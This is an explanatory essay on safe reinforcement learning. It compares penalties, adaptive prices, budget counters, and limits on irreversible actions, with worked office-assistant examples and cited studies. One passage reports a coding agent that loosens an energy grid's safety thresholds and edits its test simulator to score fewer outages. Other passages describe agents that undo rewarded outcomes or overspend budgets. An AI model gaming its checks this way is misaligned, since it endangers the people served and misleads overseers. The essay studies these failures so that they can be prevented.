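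The counterexample sets the penalty first and then picks a risk that defeats it. A designer who knows that the risk is 1 in 1,000 can choose a penalty above 9,990, and the agent will take the safe action. The argument therefore shows that no single penalty works in every environment. It does not show that there is an environment in which every penalty fails, although the proposition it supports can be read that way. *SARC* acknowledges that the example doesn't rule out every reward function, and calls it a recurring pattern, not a general theorem.

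For an office assistant, the narrower conclusion is still a serious objection to penalties. Nobody knows the exact chance that a given e-mail will expose a record, and the chance differs from one e-mail to the next. Setting a penalty therefore requires a lower bound on that chance, which is much harder to establish than the mere possibility of exposure, which is all that a ban requires someone to recognise.

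### Prices that move

A designer can adjust the penalty weight in response to the agent's behaviour instead of fixing it in advance. The weight rises when the limited quantity, such as energy use, is above its limit and falls when it is below. Most methods for learning under constraints work this way, and they are appealing because of a mathematical property called a zero duality gap.

For each penalty rate λ in the office example, take the best penalised score and add 0.2λ, the penalty for using the full budget. The total is 6 at λ = 5, 5.2 at λ = 6, and 5.4 at λ = 7. The minimum, 5.2, equals the best expected reward within the limit. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) credits Paternain and colleagues (2019) with showing that this equality holds for constrained reinforcement learning in general. The right penalty rate is therefore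 enough to calculate the best reward achievable within the limit, but it need not identify the policy that achieves it, as the tie at λ = 6 shows.

Suppose the price changes after every request by the actual cost minus 0.2 and never falls below zero. Starting from a price of 5.9, the assistant goes through this cycle:

| Request | Price before | Better route | Price after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 | Quick | 6.7 |
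| 2 | 6.7 | Slow | 6.5 |
| 3 | 6.5 | Slow | 6.3 |
| 4 | 6.3 | Slow | 6.1 |
| 5 | 6.1 | Slow | 5.9 |

The assistant takes the quick route for exactly one request in five, without choosing at random, and earns 5.2 points on average. If the quick report becomes worth 12 points, the assistant takes the quick route three times in a row before the penalty rises enough to stop it. It then returns to one in five, with the penalty fluctuating around 8. An adjustable penalty therefore keeps the assistant to the limit when the value of the quick report changes, apart from a temporary overshoot.

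But no single policy in the cycle solves the constrained problem. If the designer stops the updates and keeps the current price, the assistant will either always take the quick route or never take it.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a patrol task in which an agent moves between a base and two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return. If the agent chooses between its two available actions by flipping a fair coin, it spends exactly a third of its time in each place. A deterministic policy always leaves the base for the same region, so it never visits the other. The only weights that make the coin-flipping policy optimal give all three places the same value, and then every policy is optimal.

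Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by treating the penalty weights as part of the state. During training, the agent learns the best action for many combinations of state and weights, as if the weights were permanent. After training, the weights keep changing in response to what the agent does. They prove that the agent then meets every limit on its long-run average with probability one, and that its average reward falls short of the best possible by at most a small amount that depends on the size of the weight changes. The proof assumes that some policy meets all the limits with room to spare, that rewards are bounded, and that each period between updates gives an unbiased estimate of the averages.

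This guarantee covers only the long run. The procedure starts with all penalties at zero. In the office, with the same updates as before, the assistant would take the quick route for the first eight requests before the penalty exceeded 6. That hardly matters if it costs a few dollars, but an owner might object if it exposes eight records.

The result also depends on how quickly the policy and the penalty weight adjust. Szepesvári simulates a problem with one state and two actions in which the best policy takes each action half the time. When the policy adjusts quickly and the weight slowly, the policy keeps swinging between always taking one action and always taking the other. He notes that nearly all the papers he knows that use two speeds have the policy adjust faster. When the weight adjusts quickly and the policy slowly, the policy settles on the right mixture. Even so, he finds the oscillation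 and slow progress worrying in such a simple problem, and he had not seen a complete proof that the method works.

Changing rewards can also handle goals other than limits. Suppose the owner subtracts 7 points for each unit by which the *average* cost exceeds 0.2. The assistant's score is 4 + 6q up to q = 0.2 and 5.4 − q beyond it, so q = 0.2 is the unique best choice. This penalty works because it applies to the average over all requests, and no Markov reward can express it. An assistant could approximate it by valuing the quick route at 10 while its past average is at or below 0.2 and at 3 while it is above. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy et al., 2021) studies a broad family of such goals, which includes constrained MDPs. It shows that a fixed reward is not enough for the whole family, and recasts the problem as a game in which one player chooses the policy and another keeps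 changing the reward.

### The moving price in R2A2

R2A2, the agent architecture of Su and colleagues, also uses a moving price. With a single cost, its rule for choosing an action and updating the price is

aₜ = the action with the highest Q_R(sₜ, a) + λₜ(d − Q_C(sₜ, a))

λₜ₊₁ = max(0, λₜ + η(Q_C(sₜ, aₜ) − d))

Here Q_R and Q_C are the estimated future reward and cost of an action, d is the budget, and η sets the size of the changes to λₜ. The term λₜd is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the choice.

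In the office, with η = 1, this rule produces the five-request cycle above, so it can keep to an expected limit that no fixed penalty can reproduce, even though it always takes the highest-scoring action. This also partly reconciles Su and colleagues' deterministic policies with the need to randomise. If the current penalty counts as part of the state, one deterministic rule produces the right average over many requests. But the penalty has to carry over from one request to the next. If it started at zero for every request, the assistant would always take the quick route.

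The claim that the procedure converges to a policy within a small margin of the budgets needs some qualification. In the office example, the choices never settle on a single policy for the original state; only their average approaches the right mixture. A policy can also stay within a budget without solving the constrained problem, for example by always idling.

The rule has a bigger problem on longer tasks, because at every step it compares the cost still to come with the budget for the whole run. Suppose a task will use 15 dollars against a budget of 10. At the start, the estimate of 15 is over budget, so the penalty weight rises. Once the agent has spent 9 dollars, the remaining 6 is under budget and the weight starts to fall, although the run will still exceed its limit by 5 dollars. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues avoid this mismatch by comparing an average over a period with a limit on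 the same average. They also hold the weight constant during each period, whereas R2A2 changes it at every step.

When the budget is zero, the price never falls, and it rises only after the agent has chosen an action with an estimated cost. With a starting price of zero and η = 1, the office assistant would choose the quick route six times before the price cancelled that route's advantage. If each of those choices destroyed a file, R2A2 would have to rely on its separate filter to prevent the damage.

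### The case against penalties in deep learning

Ramirez and colleagues (2025) make a broader case against fixed penalties in the position paper *Adopt Constraints Over Penalties in Deep Learning*. Developers of neural networks often impose a requirement by adding a penalty with a fixed weight to the quantity that training minimises. They argue that there may be no weight that both satisfies the requirement and gives the best performance possible under it. They also object to the time and computing power that developers spend searching for a weight, and recommend methods that adjust the weight during training.

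The office example supports both objections. A developer who tries penalties of 5 and 7 sees only "always quick" and "always slow", and learns little about how to reach 20 per cent. Both objections are weaker for a ban, because any large enough penalty is correct and the remaining difficulties are mostly numerical.

Robotics gives some practical support for explicit limits. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier work on legged robots, explicit constraints were easier to interpret and tune because engineers could state them in physical units. It also reports that methods that keep adjusting their penalty weights need a separate estimate for each constraint and become less stable as constraints are added.

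Their own robot uses a different method, in which breaking a constraint may end the training run. This method scales down the reward when a violation occurs, including any penalties within it. If a violation halves the reward, for example, a 5-point deduction for using too much power becomes 2.5 points. Violating a hard constraint removes the deduction altogether. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues therefore replace such deductions with positive rewards for the desired behaviour, such as saving power. A designer who adds explicit limits to a system that already has penalties may need to revise those penalties as well.

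Ramirez and colleagues also value constraints for accountability, because a constraint defines success and lets developers check whether they have achieved it. The owner of the office assistant can compare its average cost with the limit of 0.2. A penalty of 6 gives an auditor no such check, because the assistant could take the quick route every time or never and either would be consistent with the penalty.

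## Resource overuse and the budget counter

Of the three risks that Su and colleagues name, resource overuse is the easiest to fit into an ordinary MDP. Spending adds up to a single number that the payment software can read at any time, and an agent can usually stop spending. An owner can therefore cap the total without working out a penalty.

### Three paid calls

Suppose the office assistant may make at most three paid database calls a day, and each run lasts one day. The designer adds the number of calls left, k, to the state, so s becomes (s, k). Every run starts with k = 3. A paid call takes the agent from (s, k) to (s′, k − 1), and any other action leaves k unchanged. The designer removes the paid call from the available actions in states where k = 0 and leaves the reward function as it was.

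No run can now contain a fourth call, however much reward that call would earn. The new model still consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a discount factor and one reward, so it is an ordinary MDP with a limit that holds in every run. The claim that an MDP "cannot encode" such a limit is therefore false in its strongest sense. Su and colleagues include an agent's memory in its state, so their own definition allows the counter. They are right only in the sense that an MDP has no counter unless someone adds one.

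The counter also helps a planner decide when a call is worth making. In an earlier example, the quick route gained 16 points over the slow one for urgent requests and 6 points for others, and one request in five was urgent. Suppose each quick route now uses a paid call, and the assistant has one call left with one more request to come after the present one. Saving the call is worth 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 6 = 8 points on average, so the assistant should use it now if the present request is urgent and save it otherwise. With two more requests to come, saving it is worth 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 8 = 9.6 points. The planner derives these values from the rewards and the calls left, so nobody has to set them. Changing the rewards changes the values but not the limit of three calls.

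A counter would also correct the fault in R2A2's rule for updating its penalty weights, because the agent could compare its future resource use with its remaining budget.

### The price in states

The counter for three calls has four possible values, zero to three, so it multiplies the number of states by four. A budget of 100 units multiplies it by 101. Three such budgets, say for dollars, tool calls and minutes, multiply it by 101³, or about 1.03 million. A problem with 1,000 states would grow to about a billion states, too many for most planners that keep a table entry for each state.

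Storing the counter is much easier than planning with it, which requires working out the best behaviour for every combination of situation and remaining budget. Blahoudek, Novotný and colleagues (2021) point out in *Efficient Strategy Synthesis for MDPs with Resource Constraints* that a binary counter needs only about as many bits as the logarithm of the capacity, whereas representing each level separately takes one state per level. Three counters that run up to 100 fit into 21 bits. A language model can read "two calls left" as a few words of text, without anyone listing the billion states.

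### Averages and discounts

The usual constrained MDP needs no counter, but it limits only the expected total, not the total in each run. An agent can therefore meet an average budget of 10 dollars by spending 100 dollars in one run in ten and nothing in the others. If the owner's payment card has a limit of 20 dollars, the 100-dollar run fails.

*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) gives a small example in which the best policy under an average limit exceeds that limit in some runs. At each step, the agent can take an action worth one point or stop for good, and its average return must not exceed 1. The standard solution takes the action with probability 1/(1 + γ) each time. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, about half of all runs end with nothing, a quarter end with exactly one point, and a quarter exceed the limit. An agent that remembers what it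 has collected could get the same average return by taking the action exactly once in every run.

An agent with a counter may still choose the less steady policy, since both policies meet the average limit and earn the same reward. The limit has to change to rule that policy out. Moghimi and Ávila Pires require the expected excess, the average of max(0, total cost − budget), to be zero. The excess is never negative, so its average can be zero only if the probability of exceeding the budget is zero. A constrained MDP can therefore also express a limit on every run, if its state includes the counter and its cost function counts only use beyond the budget.

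Discounting leaves a larger gap. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the discounted budget is 50 units. An agent that spends 1 unit per step from the start has to stop after 68 steps. But an agent that first waits 69 steps can then spend 1 unit per step forever, because its discounted total is

0.99⁶⁹ / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 49.98.

After 10,000 steps, the agent has spent 9,931 units and is still within its discounted budget. This does not depend on averaging across runs, so requiring every run to stay within the discounted budget would not prevent it.

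Under a discounted budget, whatever the agent leaves unspent grows by about 1 per cent per step. If the agent spends nothing for 69 steps, 50 units grow to 100, and it can then spend 1 unit per step indefinitely without reducing the balance. Few owners have budgets that grow this fast between tool calls. If they mean 50 units in total, the counter should add up the spending without a discount.

### Limits that hold at every moment

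McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study limits on the running total. For a run of H steps with costs c₁, c₂, … and a budget B, an anytime constraint requires

P(c₁ + … + cₖ ≤ B for every k from 1 to H) = 1.

The words "for every k" matter when costs can be negative, as when a car refuels. McMahan and Zhu note that a car "cannot run on expected or future gas", so one that runs out of fuel halfway has broken the limit even if there is a filling station further along its route.

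Policies that ignore past costs do badly under such a limit. Suppose the assistant can make two searches worth 10 points each, with a budget of 1. The first search is free half the time and costs 1 otherwise, while the second always costs 1. An assistant that can't track what the first search cost has to skip one of the two in every run, so it earns 10 points. An assistant that can track it makes the first search, adds the second whenever the first was free, and earns 15 points on average. McMahan and Zhu prove that the loss from ignoring past costs can be arbitrarily large even with one state, two actions and two steps. Setting a smaller expected budget as a safety margin doesn't solve the problem, since the resulting policy can also be arbitrarily far from the best.

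The solution generalises the three-call construction. The state includes the running total, and the designer removes any action that could take the total over budget. If a call usually costs 1 dollar but sometimes costs 5, the agent needs 5 dollars left to make it. An optimal policy for this enlarged MDP is also optimal for the original problem, and it never has to randomise, unlike the best policy under an expected limit.

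If an agent checks only its next action against the budget, it can reach a state where it is still within budget but every available action would exceed it. McMahan and Zhu show that this does not happen if every state has an action that uses none of the budget. Such an action usually exists for paid calls, because the assistant can stop buying. It usually doesn't for deleting files, so a shield has to look several steps ahead.

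Finding the best policy can still be NP-hard, even with a single state and two actions. McMahan and Zhu show this with the knapsack problem, the problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that a bag can hold. At each step, the agent takes or leaves an item. Taking it earns a reward equal to its value and uses up budget equal to its weight. With two or more limits, even finding one policy that satisfies them all is NP-hard.

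The three-call example is easy because only a few totals are possible. After 15 optional purchases at 1 dollar each, the total is one of 16 numbers. If the prices vary so that every combination of purchases has a different total, there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible totals. McMahan and Zhu's planning time grows with the number of possible totals, which they call the cost diversity. Their exact method took about a minute on a problem with 15 steps and random prices, but it runs in polynomial time if the number of limits is fixed and the costs need few digits. For example, a budget of 10 dollars counted in whole cents allows at most 1,001 totals, so the hardness result is less serious than it sounds for ordinary money budgets.

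Where prices are less convenient, McMahan and Zhu round the running total down to a coarser unit. As with McMahan's method for expected limits, the policy may overspend by a margin the designer chooses. With a margin of 10 per cent, solving a 100-step problem took two seconds. Lowering the budget beforehand prevents overspending, but here it can greatly reduce the reward, because a slight change in a price or the budget can sharply change the best achievable reward. A budget of 30 dollars pays for three calls at 10 dollars each, but only two at 10.01. Under an average limit, the same price rise would reduce the number of calls by about 0.1 per cent.

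### When the agent learns the costs by trial

A designer can remove an unaffordable action only if somebody knows what it might cost. Paid tools often have a price list, but a robot may find out how risky a movement is only by making it. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, therefore keep every action available and change the reward instead. ("Sauté" stands for "safety augmented".) They add the remaining budget z to the state, starting from the full budget d:

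zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − l(sₜ, aₜ)) / γ, with z₀ = d

Here l is the safety cost of the latest action, and dividing by γ adds the interest described above. The agent receives its normal reward as long as z is zero or more, but when z is negative it receives a penalty of n at every step instead.

Sootla and colleagues prove that if the penalty n is infinite and some policy can avoid it, the best policy stays within the budget with probability one. But no computer can train an agent with an infinite penalty, so in practice n is a large finite number, and a sufficiently rare breach may again be worth the risk. In their tests on balancing a double pendulum, fewer runs went over budget when n was raised from 0 to 100. More did when n was raised further to 10,000 or 100,000, which they attribute to numerical problems.

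The same tests show how much the counter contributes. Two methods that limit only the average cost produced careful behavior from some starting positions and careless behavior from others. When Sootla and colleagues kept the penalty but hid the remaining budget from the agent, it left much of the budget unused and performed worse at the task. Because the budget is only the starting value of z, they could train one agent on budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100, then give it any budget in that range without retraining.

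Moghimi and Ávila Pires later objected that the method's penalty is the same however large the breach, a point they credit to Jiang and colleagues (2024). An agent that is 1 unit over budget has no reason to avoid going 1,000 units over, and it learns little about which breaches are worse. They also cited a result that dynamic programming, the standard way to solve an MDP step by step, cannot optimise all-or-nothing goals of this kind when runs are endless and discounted.

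Another objection is that dividing by γ forces the agent to learn to handle a huge range of counter values. With a discount factor of 0.99, a cost of 1 at the first step lowers the counter by about 152 after 500 steps. When Moghimi and Ávila Pires tried a discounted counter in their own agent, that version did substantially worse than all the others. Sootla and colleagues set the safety discount to one in their experiments, so this defect affects their definition more than their results. They also acknowledge that they did not treat several limits at once, and that the agent can still exceed its budget during training.

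Jiang and colleagues replace the flat penalty with one that grows with the overrun. When the total first exceeds the budget, the agent loses reward in proportion to its total use so far, and it then loses more for each further unit it uses. Large breaches therefore score worse than small ones, but the reward still drops suddenly when the budget is first exceeded. Moghimi and Ávila Pires avoid this drop by keeping reward and cost separate. Their agent predicts the full distribution of the total cost and adjusts its penalty weight in response to the average excess.

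They compared this with an otherwise identical agent that limits the average cost, on a simulated driving task with a budget of 25:

| Limit applies to | Average return | Average cost | Runs over budget | Average cost of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Excess over the budget | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |

The first agent obeys its limit, yet more than a third of its runs exceed the budget of 25. The second earns about 2 per cent less return and exceeds the budget about a quarter as often. A version trained only for this budget exceeds it in 0.7 per cent of runs, with a return of 30.1. Removing the fourth paid call guarantees that no run exceeds the budget, which none of these agents achieves. Designers should therefore probably use a learned limit only where they can't know the costs beforehand.

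### Budgets that refill

Some resources, such as a robot's battery or a prepaid account, can be replenished. *Qualitative Controller Synthesis for Consumption Markov Decision Processes* (Blahoudek, Brázdil and colleagues, 2020) introduced a model for this case. A consumption MDP has a storage capacity, an amount that each action uses up, and certain reload states where the level returns to full. (It shares the abbreviation CMDP with the constrained MDP, which is a different model.) The agent must complete a task, such as reaching a target with probability one, without ever running out.

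In the 2021 paper, an agent with a capacity of 20 units can attempt to reach a target, with an even chance of success. It needs at least 10 units before an attempt to be sure of getting back to a reload state if it fails. It can't always try again, because it may run out before it succeeds, or always reload, because it would never reach the target. The right rule, which again depends on a counter, is to try when the level is 10 or more and to reload otherwise.

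Blahoudek and colleagues keep the resource level out of the list of states, and their method runs in polynomial time. They attribute this speed to the limited capacity and to treating each refill as a single event that restores the full amount. Older models in which an agent can charge by any amount have no known polynomial-time method. Their method is also fast because it only determines whether and how the agent can complete its task without running out, which is easier than also maximising a reward.

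### Budgets for language-model agents

Developers of language-model agents have adopted much the same counter. The Budget Tracker in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) adds a few lines to the model's input each round, listing how many calls to each tool the agent has used and how many remain. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) represents the remaining tool calls and output tokens as a pair of numbers that changes after each step. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) explicitly includes the remaining budget in the state, and the agent reads both the total and remaining budget in plain language at every turn.

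Showing an agent its budget is only half of the three-call construction, because the agent can still choose an action that would exceed the budget. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*. They gave agents 765 tasks, each with a budget of 50 units, and assigned every tool a random price between 5 and 50 units per call. One group of agents received no cost information, a second saw the prices and their spending so far, and a third ran under software that prevented overspending.

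| Model and condition | Tasks over budget | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, no cost information | 65.5% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, prices and spending shown | 32.8% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, budget enforced | 0% | 44.9–63.8% |
| GPT-5 nano, no cost information | 75.3% | 18.1% |
| GPT-5 nano, prices and spending shown | 12.4% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 nano, budget enforced | 0% | 52.8–76.0% |

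The ranges cover five methods of enforcement, all of which prevent overspending by design. More surprisingly, agents under all five also solved more tasks than agents that only saw their spending. This may partly reflect the scoring, since Liu and colleagues give no credit for an answer that goes over budget. The prices were also artificial, and both models were small models from 2025. A larger model might overspend less, although Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *BAGEN* only a weak correlation (about 0.35) between how capable five frontier agents were and how well they could estimate the budget they still needed.

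INTENT, the best method in the table, blocks unaffordable calls and also simulates the rest of the task before each call. It divides the price of every planned call by its estimated chance of success, so a 10-unit call that works half the time counts as 20. If the plan looks too expensive, the agent has to make another one. Because of this planning, INTENT used about three times as many tokens as the agents that only saw their spending. An agent whose owner limits only money may therefore use more of another resource.

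Lamb and colleagues train the agent to plan its resource use. They warn that a limit on average compliance across all budgets would let an agent exceed small budgets and compensate on large ones, so one of their methods adjusts a separate penalty for each budget. They also found that when training runs were cut off at the budget, the share of tasks agents solved within budget averaged 7.6 percentage points below the best method at each budget. The shortfall was 3.3 points when runs could continue past the budget but then earned no reward. A designer might therefore let the agent take actions that exceed its remaining budget during training, and remove those actions once it is in use.

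None of the trained agents stayed within every budget without a cut-off, so a hard limit still needs one. A token cut-off must also leave enough of the budget for the final answer, which uses tokens too.

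## Irreversible actions

An agent that has used up its budget can usually continue once its owner adds to it, but no later payment can restore the only copy of a deleted file. Su and colleagues list irreversible actions among the risks that an MDP cannot encode, which could mean either that the model cannot represent a lasting loss or that designers do not know in advance what people will later miss. Usually the model can represent the loss, but designers lack the information to specify it. The main exception arises when a designer who does not know the environment must specify what the agent has to remain able to do.

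### Lost options in an ordinary MDP

The value V(s) of a state is the best expected return that the agent can get from it. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which most planning methods solve:

V(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

An irreversible action leads to a state from which the agent can no longer earn certain rewards. That state has a lower value, so the action gets a lower score.

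For example, the office assistant can delete a folder to free disk space, which earns 1 point now. With probability 0.3, someone will need the folder at the next step, when having it would be worth 10 points. At a discount factor of 0.95, the expected loss from deleting it is 0.95 × 0.3 × 10 = 2.85 points, so the assistant keeps the folder. It would delete the folder only if the chance of someone needing it were below about 10.5 per cent. The model represents the deletion as permanent only by giving every later action zero probability of restoring the folder, and has no separate label for irreversible actions.

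The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed such choices in 1974, focusing on the development of natural areas. They showed that when waiting would bring information, an irreversible decision has an extra disadvantage, even for someone who does not mind risk. In the folder example, suppose the need is worth only 3 points instead of 10. Keeping the folder for good is then worth 0.855 points, less than the 1 point for deleting it now. But if the assistant waits one step and deletes the folder only if nobody needs it, the expected value is 0.95 × (0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1) = 1.52 points, so waiting is best. A planner that solves the Bellman equation accounts for this option value, the value of keeping the choice open, without a special term, because the equation includes the agent's choice at the next step.

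As with delayed penalties, discounting can make a permanent loss look small. Using the folder 100 steps from now would be worth 10 points, but after discounting, this adds only about 0.06 points to the value of keeping it, so the assistant deletes the folder.

### When the reward leaves out the need

If the reward no longer includes points for having the folder, the assistant deletes it, because free space earns 1 point. The states, actions and transition probabilities are unchanged, and they still represent the deletion as permanent.

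Designers often correct an incomplete reward after they see what went wrong. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), Alexander Turner and colleagues describe this process as a game with repeated rounds. The designer can improve the reward between rounds, but the correction comes too late if the agent has already destroyed what the better reward would have protected.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, estimate how much a designer would have to specify in advance. In one example, a coding agent maintains an energy grid's software and earns more reward when there are fewer outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It also changes the simulator that tests its code. A designer who foresaw these changes could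 rule them out, but Marklund and colleagues argue that nobody could list every failure beforehand.

They support this with a lower bound on the number of bits of information about the designer's true preferences that a safe reward must contain:

bits ≥ (1/p) × D(V†, v)

Here p is the average probability that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable single outcome. V† is the lowest acceptable value, and v is roughly the value that results when a capable agent maximises an arbitrary reward. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probabilities differ.

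With V† = 0.5, v = 0.01 and p equal to one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, roughly the text of a short novel. Marklund and colleagues expect far more because they think specifying one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes. For D to reach one terabyte with the same V†, v would have to be about 1 in 2 to the power of 16 trillion. The theorem does not show that acceptable outcomes are anywhere near that rare.

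It also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. A second version lets the agent generalise within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. An owner can often cover more cases with a general rule such as "don't delete anything you can't restore", which applies even to folders nobody has thought about.

### Tasks about what the agent could do

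That rule concerns what the agent can do, as well as what it does. Skalse and Abate call tasks of this kind modal. Their main example is the instruction to always be able to return to the start state, which an agent can obey without ever going back.

They define a modal reward R◇(s, a, τ), which may depend on the whole transition function τ as well as on the current state and action. Their Theorem 3 has two parts:

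- For every modal reward and every τ, some ordinary reward ranks all policies in the same way under that τ.
- Unless the modal reward is vacuous, no single ordinary reward does so under every τ.

The second part follows directly from their definition, since "vacuous" means that one ordinary reward already works under every τ. More importantly, a small example shows that some useful modal tasks are non-vacuous.

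Two offices have the same states and actions. In each, the assistant can leave the recycling bin alone or empty it. If it empties the bin, it can then wait or try to restore the contents. One office has backups, so restoring works there, but it never works in the other. The owner gives 1 point for emptying the bin and subtracts 10 if the assistant enters a state from which it cannot return to the starting state.

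| Policy | Score with backups | Score without backups |
|---|---|---|
| Always leave the bin alone | 0 | 0 |
| Empty the bin, then wait forever | 1 | −9 |

The two offices differ only in what the assistant could have done. Under either policy, the assistant never tries to restore anything, so each policy produces the same states and actions in both offices. An ordinary reward therefore gives each policy the same score in both offices and must rank the two policies wrongly in one office.

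This limit on form is real but narrow, because in a known environment a program can work backwards from the start to find every state that allows return, much as a shield finds its safe set, and label those states. An ordinary reward can then subtract points for leaving them. Skalse and Abate object that this is laborious and requires a detailed model of the environment, whereas the point of reinforcement learning is to pursue tasks in unknown environments. That is a good objection to relying on hand-written labels, but it does not show that an MDP cannot represent the task.

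A designer could also add "backups are running" to the state. The two offices then become parts of one larger environment, and one reward function is enough for both. But the designer has to know that backups make the difference, so the problem is again one of information.

Skalse and Abate sketch a method that learns the labels instead. Alongside its main task, the agent learns V₁(s′), which measures how well it could return to the start from the next state. It then receives the reward

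R(s, a, s′) × tanh(V₁(s′))

where tanh is a function that is zero at zero and levels off at one. If return is impossible, the agent earns nothing. They have not implemented the method, and the formula works only if the task's rewards are positive. If each step costs a point until the task is finished, an agent that enters a trap stops losing points, so the formula makes traps attractive.

### Keeping a way back

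Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, had already made the ability to return a limit on what an agent may do. They started from a weakness in the theory of exploration, which is that most methods' guarantees hold only if the environment is ergodic. In an ergodic environment the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from every mistake. But a helicopter that crashes while learning to fly cannot take off again to try something else.

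Their limit imagines that someone recalls the agent at a random time T. A policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy that would then bring the agent home with probability at least δ:

E[P(return policy reaches s₀ from S_T)] ≥ δ

The average covers the agent's uncertainty about the environment as well as ordinary chance. Suppose that a restore command either always works or never works, and the assistant considers the two cases equally likely. There is then a 50 per cent chance that no attempt will ever succeed. Averaging the transition probabilities first would give the wrong answer, because it would treat each attempt as having a separate 50 per cent chance of success, so that repeated attempts would eventually succeed.

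Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so Moldovan and Abbeel replace the limit with a stricter one that is easier to check. They first solve an ordinary MDP to find the best return policy, then use the result as the constraint in a constrained MDP. Su and colleagues could cite this as support for their recommendation, because here a constrained MDP limits irreversible actions. But the cost function comes from the return calculation, which a constrained MDP does not include by default.

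The main test simulated a rover on two square kilometres of Martian terrain. The rover could drive down steep slopes but climb only gentle ones, so it could enter craters that it could not leave. Moldovan and Abbeel measured how much uncertainty about the height of the terrain it removed in 15,000 steps:

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
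| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

Without a limit, the rover soon got stuck in a crater. The safety limit therefore improved exploration, although the results come from a single area and may depend on its shape. When the required chance was set to 1, the rover could not explore at all.

A requirement that the agent be able to return to an earlier state can be too strict or too weak. It forbids useful irreversible actions, such as shredding documents that the law requires the owner to destroy. It also does nothing to prevent further damage once an action has made return impossible, because the probability of return stays at zero whatever the agent does next.

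### Measuring what an action puts out of reach

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, illustrate the first problem with an omelette. An agent cannot make one without breaking eggs, so an agent that must always be able to restore the starting state can never make it, however large the reward. They prefer a penalty:

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

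The baseline s′ is a state used for comparison, such as the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The function d measures how far the actual state deviates from the baseline, and β sets the weight of the penalty for that deviation. With a suitable β, the agent breaks eggs to make an omelette but walks around a vase instead of knocking it over to save a second.

A simple choice of d is unreachability, which equals 1 if the agent can no longer get back to the baseline. This has the same fault as a limit on return, since breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability instead, which averages the loss over all states:

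d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can reach state x from state s. Its undiscounted form is the highest probability with which the agent can ever reach x.

In one experiment, an agent had to push a box out of its way. The shortest path left the box permanently stuck in a corner, while a slightly longer path left it movable. Under the unreachability penalty, the agent took the shortest path because either push made the exact starting state unreachable. With relative reachability, it took the longer path because pushing the box into the corner made many more states unreachable.

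Relative reachability is less sensitive to the amount of damage than this result suggests. If a disk has 20 files that the assistant can delete but never restore, each combination of surviving files is one state, so there are 2²⁰ states, or about a million. Deleting one file makes half of them unreachable, and deleting another does the same to half of the remainder.

| Files deleted | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Loss averaged over one goal per file |
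|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.50 |

Under relative reachability, the tenth file adds only about 0.001 to the penalty. The last column uses 20 goals instead of states. Each goal requires a different file, and the penalty increases evenly. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving important states more weight, which could help, but someone would have to supply the weights. The exact calculation also compares every pair of states, about a trillion for the disk, so it is impractical beyond small grids, as they acknowledge.

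### What counts as doing nothing

Different baselines cause different errors. Krakovna and colleagues tested an agent in a small restaurant where a conveyor belt carried sushi to a hungry customer. When the baseline was the starting state, agents with relative-reachability penalties took the sushi off the belt, which kept the customer from eating it. Eating the sushi is irreversible, and the penalty applied no matter who caused the change.

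Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had never acted removes this incentive, but it gives the agent a reason to undo what it was rewarded for. In a second test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt that would have carried it to its destruction. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted.

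The stepwise baseline avoids both errors because it is the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. To catch delayed damage, the comparison also covers what would follow from each state if the agent did nothing from then on. Relative reachability performed well in all three tests with this baseline. Given a model of the environment, the penalty depends only on the current state, the action and the resulting state, so it is an ordinary Markov reward. This agrees with the first part of the theorem by Skalse and Abate.

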